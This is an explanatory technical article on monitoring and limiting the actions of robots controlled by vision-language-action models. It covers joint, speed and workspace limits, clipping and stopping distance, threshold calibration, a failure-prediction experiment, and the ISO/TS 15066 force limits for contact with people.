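# Checking what robots do: kinematic limits, force limits, collision prediction and the analysis of action sequences

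## What does an AI model send to a robot, and where can it be checked?

Robot action monitoring means checking a robot's motion commands, and the motion they produce, while the robot works. It includes limiting position, speed and contact force; predicting collisions; and judging an action by the trajectory it belongs to, which is the whole movement that a series of actions produces. Much of this is older than AI models in robots. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the industrial arms of the 1980s and 1990s, which followed fixed trajectories and predefined logic. An engineer could study such a path before the arm ran it.

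A vision-language-action model (VLA model) is a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction in ordinary language to robot actions. It generates the motion afresh each time, often in a scene that nobody arranged in advance. *OpenVLA* introduced an open-source example with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 recorded demonstrations on real robots. Because nobody can inspect the motion beforehand, something has to check it as it happens.

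### From an instruction to a motion

Suppose a person tells a robot arm to put the cup on the shelf. Cameras supply one or more images, and sensors in the joints may add the arm's current posture. Most vision-language-action (VLA) models process this input in three parts, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026). A visual encoder turns the images into lists of numbers, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into commands. Some decoders are slow because they choose the numbers one at a time from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model chooses words. Others compute all the values in one pass, or start from random noise and reshape it into an action over a few rounds (diffusion and flow matching).

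Most of these models learn by imitating what a human operator did in a similar scene. Their training objective has no term for force, distance or injury.

An action is one command to the robot. For OpenVLA it consists of seven numbers, which Jetson AI Lab lists as the change in the gripper's position along three axes, the change in its roll, pitch and yaw, and the state of the gripper. One step towards the cup might look like this (the values are illustrative):

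[0.012, −0.004, 0.020, 0.00, 0.02, −0.01, 1]

With x pointing forward, y left and z up, the gripper should move 12 mm forward, 4 mm right and 20 mm up, tilt by one or two hundredths of a radian, and stay open. The displacement is √(0.012² + 0.004² + 0.020²) ≈ 0.024 m. The gripper moves at about 0.12 m/s if the robot takes five such actions a second, and 0.47 m/s if it takes twenty. A speed check therefore needs the action rate as well as the seven numbers.

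Checking an action also requires knowing its format. *Action Representations*, a guide to the open-source robotics library LeRobot, distinguishes absolute actions, which state a target, from relative and delta actions, which state a change. A relative action gives the change from the robot's position when the model made its prediction, and a delta action gives the change from the previous step. Four relative actions of 5 degrees from the same prediction therefore leave a joint 5 degrees from its start, while four delta actions of 5 degrees leave it 20 degrees away.

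VLA models now commonly output an action chunk, a short series of actions from one call of the network. *VLALagBench* (2026) distinguishes the number of actions the model predicts from the number the robot executes before switching to a newer chunk. In its example, the model predicts ten actions, the robot executes five, and the next chunk replaces the remaining five.

A low-level controller then converts the requested gripper movement into joint movements and drives the motors. It runs far faster than the model. *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026) reports that most VLA models run at 3 to 10 calls a second, while industrial controllers need 500 or more inputs a second. Hugging Face's *Robots*, the reference page for the machines that LeRobot supports, gives a control step of 0.004 seconds, or 250 steps a second,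 for the Unitree G1 humanoid.

Chunks bridge the gap between the two rates, but they make the robot move for stretches without a new image. In the simulations of *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a faster variant of OpenVLA used one action every 50 milliseconds but called its network only once every eight actions, so it went 400 milliseconds between new images. Slowing control to 5 actions a second lengthened that interval to 1.6 seconds, and acting without new images accounted for about 78 percent of the resulting loss in task success. Objects in that benchmark move only when the robot moves them, but people move on their own, and a hand moving at 1 m/s covers 40 cm in 400 milliseconds.

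On real hardware, computing time adds further delay. A UR10e arm in *vla.cpp* (2026) executed 25 actions at 20 a second and then waited for the next chunk. The request took between 0.11 and 3.65 seconds depending on the computing set-up, and the average rate ranged from 17.7 actions a second with the fastest set-up to 5.0 with the slowest. A robot that keeps moving while the model computes avoids the pause but acts on older images. *vla.simd* (2026) gives the minimum age of these images as d = ⌈f × T⌉ control steps, where f is the controller's rate and T is the time the model needs to answer. At 30 steps a second and an answer time of 0.2 seconds, every action is based on an image at least six steps old.

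On a legged robot, the arm and body can run on different schedules. In *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026), a four-legged robot's arm received ten actions as a single two-second trajectory, while a separate program sent commands to the walking base 50 times a second. One-second plans had made the arm jerky because each new plan arrived before the motion had settled.

### Joint angles, gripper pose and the Jacobian

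A robot arm is a chain of rigid links with a motor at each joint. The joint angles determine its posture. The gripper pose is the gripper's position and orientation, described by six numbers. Forward kinematics computes the pose from the joint angles and link lengths. Inverse kinematics finds joint angles that bring the gripper to a desired pose.

A flat arm with two links, 0.4 m and 0.3 m long, is enough to show the calculation. If the shoulder angle is q₁ and the elbow angle q₂, the gripper is at

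x = 0.4 cos q₁ + 0.3 cos(q₁ + q₂)
y = 0.4 sin q₁ + 0.3 sin(q₁ + q₂)

With q₁ = 30° and q₂ = 60°, that gives x = 0.35 m and y = 0.50 m.

The Jacobian is the table of numbers that converts joint speeds into gripper speed for the arm's current posture. Engineers write this as v = J(q) q̇, where q̇ is the joint speeds. In the posture above, turning the shoulder alone at 1 radian per second moves the gripper at 0.61 m/s. The same shoulder speed moves it at 0.70 m/s when the arm is straight and at 0.21 m/s when the elbow is folded to 150°. A limit on joint speed therefore does not by itself limit how fast the gripper reaches a person. The elbow has its own position and Jacobian, so a monitor that tracks only the gripper will miss an elbow that swings into someone.

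### Why a check on the words misses physical harm

Chatbot safeguards check text. The instruction "Put the cup on the shelf" would pass any of them, but the robot's arm could still hit the person standing beside it in the face. Ma and colleagues explain that physical safety depends on geometry, friction, force and timing, which language leaves out. They mention manipulators that pressed too hard or chose unstable grasps after instructions such as "move quickly" or "clear the area".

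Safety depends as much on the state as on the command. The state comprises the positions and velocities of the robot and of everything around it that matters to safety. A command to lower the gripper by 2 cm sets a cup down on an empty shelf, but crushes somebody's fingers if they are on the shelf. Ma and colleagues conclude from this that checking an action once, before execution, is fundamentally insufficient. Their argument is sound against a check based only on the action, but much weaker against one that measures the state and repeats the test at every step.

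Some VLA models write a plan in words before they move, but their actions don't always follow it. In the opening example of *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the plan correctly names the soup, but the gripper takes the cream cheese. On familiar tasks the written plans were always right, and most failures arose in the step from plan to action. To reduce these failures, the system samples several action sequences, simulates each, and executes the one whose predicted result a separate vision-language model finds closest to the plan. This raised task success by 8 percent on familiar tasks. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) found that eight of ten driving models also went wrong in the step from plan to action, and that the manoeuvres they described were often better than the ones they carried out.

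The instruction can have little effect on how the robot moves. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model on images alone, with the instruction masked, and it still completed 44.6 percent of trials across 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8 percent for the version that received the instruction. The training and test scenes were so similar that the model could usually infer the task from the image. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the word "red" could trigger a learned downward movement regardless of where the red object was. Even a perfect check of the instruction's text may therefore do little to help an operator predict where the arm will go.

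### Where a monitor and a filter sit

A monitor watches actions or states and raises an alarm. A safety filter sits between the policy (whatever chooses the robot's next action, here the VLA model) and the motors, and changes or blocks unsafe actions. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design with both. Its monitoring layer collects risk signals from perception, planning and control. In its intervention layer, one gate sends bad plans back and another corrects commands just before execution.

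They argue that these filters should sit outside the model. Safety training may improve a model's typical behaviour, but if it fails in an unfamiliar situation, nothing else stops the bad action from reaching the motors. Their position paper supports the design with reasoning but does not test it. They also concede that filters need a definition of what is unsafe and a reasonably accurate model of how the robot moves, both of which are harder to provide in cluttered everyday settings.

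What a check can see depends on its place in the chain.

| Place of the check | What passes through | Typical rate | What the check can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Instruction, perhaps a written plan | Once per task or subtask | The stated purpose | The motion |
| After the model | Action chunk | 3–10 times a second | The intended motion over the length of the chunk | Changes in the scene since the last image |
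| Before each action | One action and the measured posture | 5–30 times a second | The next small movement from where the arm really is | People and objects, unless it has sensors for them |
| In the low-level controller | Motor commands | 250–500 times a second or more | Joint positions and speeds, often motor load | What the arm is touching, and why |

Checking the whole chunk of actions covers the most future motion but relies on the oldest information. The controller has the most recent measurements and can detect within milliseconds that the arm has met resistance, but it cannot tell from motor load alone whether the resistance comes from a cup or a person's wrist.

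### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Four things can be checked about an action: whether it is within limits, whether it is safe, whether the task will succeed, and whether the task itself is acceptable. The answers can differ, as the sample action above shows. At twenty actions a second, it moves the gripper at 0.47 m/s, well under the 1.7 m/s limit that Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* sets for one of the company's arms. Whether it is safe depends on who is standing in the way, and sometimes on what the robot did earlier. Even a safe action may lead to the wrong cup. And if the cup holds bleach and the shelf is where a child's drinks are kept, the robot should not do the task even if it moves gently.

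A robot can stay within its limits and still fail at its task. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, recorded the actions of three learned policies in simulation and tested which signals predicted task failure. Each signal was scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run ranks above a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting speed-limit violations scored 0.41, 0.52 and 0.69 for the three policies, compared with 0.79, 0.91 and 0.93 for counting how often the commands reversed direction. One policy failed in 19 of 50 runs, mostly with actions that looked physically normal but did not complete the task.

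Gupta calls this a strong negative result about speed checks, which is accurate for the third question. But speed limits exist to reduce harm, which the experiment did not measure, so a limit may reduce harm well even if it does not predict success. The policies were also small, with at most 262 million parameters, and Gupta leaves open whether the pattern holds for OpenVLA or for π0, a VLA model from Physical Intelligence. The reverse case matters too, since benchmarks record robots that finish the task but break a safety rule on the way.

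Checks on actions address the first two questions. They address the fourth only when the motion itself causes the harm. For example, a force limit softens a blow whether the instruction was innocent or malicious. Kim and colleagues give the standard counterexample of a robot handing over a knife in a context where this is dangerous. The movement can be slow and collision-free, in which case a physical filter would not stop it.

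### What open deployment code checks by default

Gupta also claims, from a reading of the code, that OpenVLA's deployment script sends raw outputs to the motors without checking any bounds, and that π0 streams its actions over a network connection without validating them. Isaac Lab Arena's *OpenPi* confirms the network arrangement for π0. It describes a server that runs the model and a thin client that sends observations and receives actions, and it mentions no check between them. The openpi guide has users embed the client in their own robot code, which is one place they could add a check.

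More information is public about LeRobot, and it partly supports Gupta. The library's command for sending an action can clip the action, using a setting that caps the change requested in a single command. The default is "None" on every arm for which Hugging Face lists this setting, so there is no cap until the user chooses one. Two arms, the OpenArm and the reBot, have a separate setting for joint limits. The configuration of the Unitree G1 humanoid lists neither setting.

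Another LeRobot component keeps the gripper inside a box. Gupta describes it as "non-composable, and easy to omit". "Easy to omit" is fair, because Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes the component as a step that the user adds to a pipeline. "Non-composable" fits badly, because Hugging Face's *Processors* defines a pipeline as a chain of such steps. The example box in *LeRobot documentation* extends 1.0 in each direction along each axis, which is generous for a desktop arm if the unit is metres.

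Trossen Robotics' *Aloha* configuration, for a two-armed research robot, limits each motor to 5 degrees of movement per command by default. That allows 100 degrees per second at 20 commands per second and 250 degrees per second at 50 commands per second, so the cap sets a maximum speed only once the command rate is fixed. Trossen Robotics also sets a limit for its newer arms, warns that the limit may make remote operation less smooth, and gives the option that removes it.

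Industrial arms have built-in checks that work whatever the model sends, but these can cover less than a buyer might assume. For example, users of Universal Robots' arms can define planes that the robot must not cross. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Planes*, these planes restrict only the elbow and the user-defined spheres around the tool, with no guarantee for the rest of the arm.

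## What do limits on joint position and speed catch?

Safety planes are one example of a kinematic limit, which bounds position, speed, acceleration or jerk without considering force. To check such a limit, the software only compares a number with a threshold, and it needs no camera. Most arms also limit the torque (turning force) of each joint. The table lists Franka Robotics' published limits for the first joint of its Research 3 arm, along with the damage that each limit mainly prevents.

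| Limit | What it bounds | Value for joint 1 | What it mainly prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | Angle of the joint | ±2.90 rad (±166°) | Links hitting their end stops, torn cables |
| Workspace | Position of the gripper, sometimes of the elbow | Chosen by the user | Collisions with tables and walls |
| Speed | Change of angle per second | 2.62 rad/s (150°/s) | Hard impacts, long stopping distances |
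| Acceleration | Change of speed per second | 10 rad/s² | Overloaded gears, slipping or spilled loads |
| Jerk | Change of acceleration per second | 5,000 rad/s³ | Vibration and shocks to the gears |
| Torque | Turning force of the joint | 87 Nm | Overheated motors, strong squeezing |

Robot arms react differently to a command that breaks a limit. The Franka arm aborts the motion at once if a joint command exceeds the position, speed, acceleration or jerk limit. For torque, Franka Robotics only recommends staying within the limit, and the arm adjusts the motion to respect it. Universal Robots' arms cut motor power immediately when a joint exceeds its factory-set torque, according to the company's *Safety Functions Table*. They can also slow down before they reach a position or speed limit.

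A manufacturer's limits may protect only the arm. Franka Robotics (2025) says its internal supervision is meant to prevent the robot from damaging itself, and it allows the Research 3 to move its gripper at up to 3 m/s. Speed limits that protect people must be based on injury data and are usually far lower.

### Clipping a command

The simplest way to enforce a limit is clipping, which replaces a value outside the permitted range with the nearest value inside it. SafeContract, the tool Gupta built to monitor learned policies, first clips each joint's target to its position bounds. It then caps the change from the previous command and clips the result to the bounds again.

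The two-link arm from the previous section has its shoulder at 30° and its elbow at 60°. The shoulder may not go beyond 35°, the elbow must stay between 20° and 150°, and neither joint may move more than 3° per command. At 20 commands a second, the maximum speed is 60° per second.

| Step | Shoulder | Elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Current angle | 30° | 60° |
| Angle the policy requests | 36° | 50° |
| After clipping to the bounds | 35° | 50° |
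| After capping the step at 3° | 33° | 57° |
| After clipping to the bounds again | 33° | 57° |

The second clip changes nothing here. It matters only if a joint starts outside its bounds, for example because somebody has pushed the arm. Suppose the shoulder is at 40° and the policy requests 30°. The speed limit allows a move only to 37°, which is still out of bounds, so the second clip moves the target to the 35° bound. This 5° step brings the joint back within its position limit but exceeds the speed limit. A gentler design would let the joint return at the permitted speed.

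Software should also reject invalid numbers before it clips anything. In standard computer arithmetic, comparing a "not a number" value with a limit returns false, so a test for "greater than the limit" lets the value through. PickNik's *Joint Velocity Controller*, whose uses include remote operation and learned policies, rejects such values in the incoming command, the joint measurements and its own output.

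### Keeping the path while slowing down

Clipping each joint separately changes the direction of the motion. The request above would have moved the gripper 34 mm to the left in an almost straight line. The clipped command moves it 18 mm left and 11 mm backwards, nearly 30° off course, because the cap removed 70 percent of the elbow's movement but only half of the shoulder's. The arm might now hit a glass that the requested path would have avoided.

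Slowing all joints by the same factor avoids this problem. The right factor is the largest one, up to 1, that keeps every joint within its limit:

s = min(1, 3/6, 3/10) = 0.3

The shoulder then moves 1.8° and the elbow 3°, which takes the gripper 11 mm left and less than 0.2 mm backwards. PickNik's controller scales commands in this way. *Collaborative Conversation in Safe Multimodal Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) finds the scaling factor by optimisation and includes the joints' acceleration limits, so that the robot does not slow down too abruptly.

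Scaling makes the movement take longer, so a gripper that closes on the tenth action may close before the arm reaches the cup. With delta actions, the arm also falls short of its goal until the policy receives a new image and corrects the error.

Slowing a robot down doesn't help when its path leads out of the permitted area. In a test in *Kinematic Control of Redundant Robots* (2022), the controller slowed the task after about two seconds to keep three joints within their speed limits, and the gripper's tracking error grew. A second later, the planned path crossed a position limit. The gripper stopped at the limit in that direction and continued to follow the plan in the other two directions. *Safety in human-multi robot collaborative scenarios* (2021) describes a method in which the robot first slows down on its path and leaves the path only if slowing is not enough.

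### Stopping distance

A joint that moves at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels

v/2 × v/a = v²/(2a)

A joint moving at 2.62 rad/s and decelerating at 10 rad/s² travels 0.34 rad, or 20°, before it stops. Doubling the speed quadruples this distance. Any delay before braking starts adds a distance equal to the speed multiplied by the delay.

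The same formula gives a speed limit near a joint stop. A joint at distance d from its limit can stop in time only if v²/(2a) ≤ d, which means

v ≤ √(2ad)

Franka Robotics uses this rule with a safety margin. For joint 1, it assumes braking at 6 rad/s² and subtracts 0.66 rad/s from the result. The joint may move at up to 1.79 rad/s when it is 0.5 rad from the limit and up to 0.44 rad/s when it is 0.1 rad away. It may not move towards the limit in the last 2°, and it may use its full speed only when it is more than 51° away. For users who prefer fixed limits, the company suggests ±2.35 rad and 2 rad/s for this joint, which reduces its range by about a fifth and its speed by about a quarter.

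The formula assumes continuous checking, but software checks at intervals. At 20 checks a second, a joint moving at 2 rad/s travels 0.1 rad between checks. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) therefore applies the formula to the position the joint will reach after the next control step.

Some robots use a simpler, linear rule. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) lets each positioning joint approach its limit at no more than five times the remaining distance per second. A joint moving at that maximum has to decelerate at a rate of five times its current speed per second. At 2.62 rad/s that would be 13 rad/s², more than the Franka arm's acceleration limit of 10 rad/s². The linear rule is safe only if the motors can produce the deceleration it requires at the highest permitted speed.

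A jerk limit protects the gears but lengthens the stop, because the braking must build up and fade gradually. If the braking takes T seconds to reach full strength and T seconds to fade, the stopping distance grows by vT/2. With Franka's jerk limit, T is 2 milliseconds and the extra distance is negligible. A lower limit of 50 rad/s³ would raise T to 0.2 seconds and increase the stopping distance from 20° to 35°. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020) accounts for this by calculating the highest acceleration at the next step that still lets the joint arrive at its position limit with zero speed.

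Joints also differ in how long they need to stop. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), the joint that needs the most time brakes as hard as it can, and the others brake proportionally less so that they all stop at the same time.

PickNik's controller predicts in every cycle whether a joint would pass its limit even under full braking, and stops the arm before that happens. It calculates this from the last command it sent, without checking how closely the arm is following its commands. If commands stop arriving, it waits 0.2 seconds by default before braking. A joint moving at 1 rad/s can travel 0.2 rad in that time, and another 0.05 rad while braking at 10 rad/s².

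Users can set a maximum stopping distance for Universal Robots' arms. The arm then slows down whenever it would need a longer distance to stop, as the company's *Configurable Safety Functions* explains. The company states a tolerance of 40 mm for this function, and an installer has to add that to the clearance around the arm.

### Singularities

Near some postures, called singularities, a small movement of the gripper requires very high joint speeds. The two-link arm reaches one when it is fully stretched. In that posture, both joints can move the gripper only sideways, so no joint speed can pull it straight back.

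Suppose the gripper should move straight back towards the shoulder at 0.1 m/s. The elbow speed this requires is

v × r / (0.4 × 0.3 × sin q₂)

where r is the distance from shoulder to gripper and q₂ is the elbow angle. With the elbow bent to 60°, the elbow must turn at 0.59 rad/s. At 10° it must turn at 3.3 rad/s, and at 2° at 16.7 rad/s. The Franka arm's elbow joint is limited to 2.62 rad/s. A check on gripper speed alone would pass all three commands, since 0.1 m/s is slow, but a joint speed limit catches the last two. Universal Robots lists singularities as one of the risks that its joint speed limit reduces.

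Position limits don't necessarily keep an arm away from these postures. The Franka arm is fully stretched when joint 4 is at −0.467 rad, which is within the permitted range of −3.08 to −0.12 rad. Even the narrower range that the company suggests includes it.

Engineers measure the distance from a singularity with the manipulability, w = √det(JJᵀ), where J is the Jacobian. For the two-link arm, w is 0.104 at an elbow angle of 60° and 0.004 at 2°. The needle-insertion robot in *Dexterous Control of an 11-DOF Redundant Robot for CT-Guided Needle Insertion* (2025) has more joints than its task needs and uses the spare ones to keep w high. MoveIt, an open-source package for robot motion, slows the arm near a singularity and halts it at a separate threshold.

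### Choosing the thresholds

Most developers set thresholds by hand. *LabGuard* (2026), a system of safety checks for laboratory robots, uses a fixed box for the gripper, 80 percent of each joint's maximum speed and a fixed margin before each joint limit. It claims no formal guarantee for these thresholds.

Hand-set limits can be far too loose or too tight. The example in Hugging Face's guide to action processing lets the gripper move 0.20 m per step. At 20 steps a second, that is 4 m/s, which is faster than the Franka arm is allowed to move. Yet the same guide advises users to start with tight bounds. Gupta found that a common speed threshold of 0.05 was too tight and clipped a significant fraction of the actions in expert demonstrations.

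Conformal calibration derives the threshold from data. The developer gives each example in a calibration set a score, such as how far an action lies from the usual range, and sorts the scores. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) gives the standard rule: with m scores and an accepted error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉

With 99 scores and an error rate of 5 percent, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new example exceeds it with a probability of at most 5 percent. With fewer than 19 scores at the same error rate, k is larger than the number of scores, m, and the rule gives no finite threshold.

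This guarantee holds only if the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that it could equally well have been one of them. A new room, a new object or a policy that moves differently from the human demonstrators can break that assumption. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states that the guarantee for its own alarm threshold covers only successful runs in familiar conditions. More importantly, the rule only limits how often the check interferes with normal motion. It isn't based on which speeds cause injury, so if the demonstrators moved dangerously fast, the threshold will permit dangerous speeds.

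Gupta calibrated SafeContract's position bounds in this way, splitting the demonstrations 80/20 between the two parts of the procedure. With α at 5 percent, the bounds contained 97.9 percent of held-out data and were 25 percent tighter than a common rule of four standard deviations. Gupta used a simpler method for the speed limits, setting them at the 99th percentile of the step-to-step changes in the demonstrations, which carries no such guarantee.

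### The SafeContract experiment

Gupta simulated 200 runs of PushT, a two-dimensional task of pushing a block onto a target, with each of two policies: Diffusion Policy, which turns random noise into actions, and VQ-BeT, which picks movements from a learned vocabulary. A third policy, ACT, which outputs actions in chunks, did 50 runs in which two arms with 14 joints in total transferred a cube. Gupta did these 450 runs without enforcement, then repeated them with SafeContract correcting the actions.

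The AUROC values come from comparing every failed run with every successful one. If two failed runs score 9 and 4 and three successful runs score 2, 3 and 5, the failed run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

| Policy | Task | Runs scored | Speed violations | Jerk | Direction reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | PushT | 100 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| ACT | Cube transfer | 50 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
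| VQ-BeT | PushT | 100 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Direction reversals indicated failure for all three policies, probably because a policy that moves back and forth is making no progress. Jerk indicated failure reliably only for VQ-BeT, whose motion can jump when it switches from one entry in its vocabulary to another. For Diffusion Policy, runs with more speed violations were slightly more likely to succeed, which Gupta attributes to larger, more confident movements in successful runs.

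The weak result for speed is less surprising given how Gupta set the limits. Counting violations of a 99th-percentile limit mostly measures how fast the robot moves, because the fastest 1 percent of normal movements exceed it. On a robot with 14 joints, about 13 percent of the demonstrated steps would break at least one limit if the joints varied independently.

Gupta calculated each measure over a whole run, so the 0.93 for reversals describes how well that measure sorts finished runs, and an alarm during the run might come too late. The explanation by policy type is weaker still, because it depends on a single policy with a movement vocabulary, and ACT did a different task from the other two. Gupta also writes that Diffusion Policy fails by stalling, but the stall measure scored 0.50 for that policy, no better than chance. The work has one independent author, covers two tasks and includes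 no real robot.

Evidence from larger models partly supports Gupta. In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small failure detector for OpenVLA, π0 and two other VLA models. It uses the overall size of the commands and how much successive action chunks differ on the future steps where they overlap. It reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.83 using only the first quarter of each run. Command size may therefore be informative when combined with other signals, even though counting speed-limit violations is not. However, the detector classified only 11 of 24 trials correctly on a real humanoid.

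A speed limit can still reduce harm, because the energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed. Halving the speed removes three quarters of the energy, whether or not the task succeeds. Universal Robots says the joint speed limit affects the energy transferred in a contact more than any other safety function. Testing this on a learned policy would mean measuring impacts with and without the limit.

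Gupta's experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much enforcement reduces task success. When SafeContract corrected the actions, the success rate fell from 58 to 57 percent for Diffusion Policy, from 56.5 to 54.5 percent for VQ-BeT and from 62 to 56 percent for ACT. Gupta reports that none of these differences is statistically significant. But each condition had only 50 runs, so the result for ACT is compatible with anything from a loss of about 25 percentage points to a gain of about 13.

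## How hard may a robot strike or squeeze a person?

Safety engineers calculate a robot's speed limit from the force that a human body part can tolerate.

The tolerable force depends on the type of contact. A transient contact is a brief impact from which the body part can recoil, as when a gripper knocks a raised hand aside. A quasi-static contact is sustained pressure, typically on a body part trapped against a table or wall. Limits for both come mainly from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for robots that work beside people. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) gives the specification's limits for the back of the non-dominant hand as 280 N during the first half second of contact and 140 N after that. The lower figure is about the weight of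 a 14 kg suitcase.

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a critical review of these limits, explains that the limit for brief impacts is twice the limit for sustained pressure, except on the skull, forehead and face, where the two are equal. ISO carried the limits over unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, its standard for robot installations.

### Where the limits come from

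The pressure limits come from the University of Mainz, where researchers slowly pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when each person first felt pain. The force limits seem to have a weaker basis. In *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) trace the existing limits and the accompanying stiffness values to a literature survey, and write that nobody had verified them on human subjects. They presumably mean the force limits, since the Mainz researchers did measure pressures on people.

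Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, ran its own experiments between 2015 and 2019. Behrens and Pliske (2019) describe the two machines used in *Human-Robot Collaboration*. In the clamping tests, a supervisor turned a hand crank that pushed a probe against the subject, who flipped a switch at the first slight pain. In the impact tests, a pendulum of about 6 or 16 kg struck the subject at increasing speed until the subject said "stop". Sleep masks and headphones kept the subjects from tensing their muscles in advance. Physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it.

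The table compares the Mainz pressures in ISO/TS 15066 with the values that Behrens and Pliske propose for future standards. The values in the force columns are also proposals.

| Body location | Clamping pressure, ISO/TS 15066 (N/cm²) | Clamping pressure, proposed (N/cm²) | Clamping force, proposed (N) | Impact force, proposed (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 100 | 130 |
| Temple | 110 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
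| Breastbone | 120 | 70 | 90 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Forearm muscle | 190 | 60 | 100 | 170 |
| Back of non-dominant hand | 190 | 180 | 140 | 250 |
| Pad of non-dominant forefinger | 270 | 80 | 160 | 410 |
| Thigh | 250 | 80 | 160 | 220 |
| Shin | 220 | 210 | 150 | 270 |

The two sets of pressures agree for the shin and the back of the hand, where bone lies close to the skin, but differ by a factor of three or more for the abdomen and the fingertip. Behrens and Pliske don't believe that the Mainz values represent actual pain thresholds, and they mention a South Korean study with results close to their own. Their clamping pressures come from only 11 people, but the forces at which pain began differed much less between the Mainz study and theirs, so the pressures probably differ because of how the teams measured or processed them.

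The proposed forces also cast doubt on the rule that an impact may exert twice as much force as a clamp. The ratio of impact force to clamping force is 2.6 for the fingertip but only 1.3 for the abdomen and 1.2 for the breastbone. If these measurements are right, doubling the clamping limit allows too much force on parts of the trunk.

Contact within the limits can still hurt. ISO/TS 15066 and the Fraunhofer proposals both set the limit at the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds, so three quarters of the thresholds lie below it. A blunt clamp on the back of the non-dominant hand started to hurt at a median of 107 N, and at 21 N in the most sensitive case, while the proposed limit is 140 N.

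Researchers disagree about whether pain is the right criterion. Zanella and colleagues regard it as cautious, because pain normally sets in before injury. They add that injury data come mainly from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which reveal little about mild injuries. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in a paper named after the specification, *ISO/TS 15066*, object that a risk assessment has to rate how severe an injury could be, which a pain threshold doesn't show. Pain seems the more usable measure for setting speeds near people as long as data on mild injuries are so scarce. But the Fraunhofer subjects were healthy and of working age, and the Mainz subjects were healthy adults, so neither study shows how much margin the limits leave for a child or a frail older person, whom a household robot may well meet.

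Engineers have to check both force and pressure. Behrens and Pliske describe the permitted force as the pressure limit times the contact area, capped at the force limit. For the back of the hand, with limits of 190 N/cm² and 140 N, a corner that touches 0.1 cm² may press with only 19 N. Above 0.74 cm², the force limit applies, and a larger area no longer raises the permitted force. Zanella and colleagues write that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² lets the robot move twice as fast, but that holds only while pressure is the tighter limit, so on these figures it would not apply to the back of the hand.

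### From a force to a speed

ISO/TS 15066 converts force limits into speed limits with a simple collision model, which Zanella and colleagues derive step by step. The model treats the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, joined by a spring of stiffness k that represents the tissue. These are effective masses, meaning the inertia of each at the point of contact and in the direction of contact.

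The robot arrives at speed v and the hand is at rest. The spring compresses until both move at the same speed. Since momentum stays constant, that speed is

v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H)

The kinetic energy was ½ m_R v² before contact and is now ½ (m_R + m_H) v*². The difference has gone into the tissue:

ΔE = ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within its limit:

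v = F / √(μk)

For the hand, Kirschner and colleagues quote an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m) from ISO/TS 15066. If the robot has an effective mass of 5 kg, the reduced mass μ is 0.54 kg. A hand trapped on a table cannot recoil, so the model treats its mass as infinite, and μ rises to the robot's 5 kg.

| Situation | Force limit | μ | Energy in the tissue | Permitted speed |
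|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand free to recoil | 280 N | 0.54 kg | 0.52 J | 1.40 m/s |
| Trapped hand, limit for the first half second | 280 N | 5 kg | 0.52 J | 0.46 m/s |
| Trapped hand, limit for sustained pressure | 140 N | 5 kg | 0.13 J | 0.23 m/s |

The sample action from the first section has a speed of 0.47 m/s at twenty actions a second. This is a third of the permitted speed for a free hand but twice the strictest limit for a trapped hand. At five actions a second, the action stays within all three limits.

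Mistaking a trapped hand for a free one is dangerous. At 1.4 m/s, the robot carries 4.9 J of kinetic energy, and a free hand absorbs about a tenth of that before it moves away. If the hand is against a table, the model predicts a peak force of about 860 N, three times the limit for an impact.

In *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) call the model highly conservative because it assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues argue convincingly that the force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, before any bounce, so bouncing cannot change the peak.

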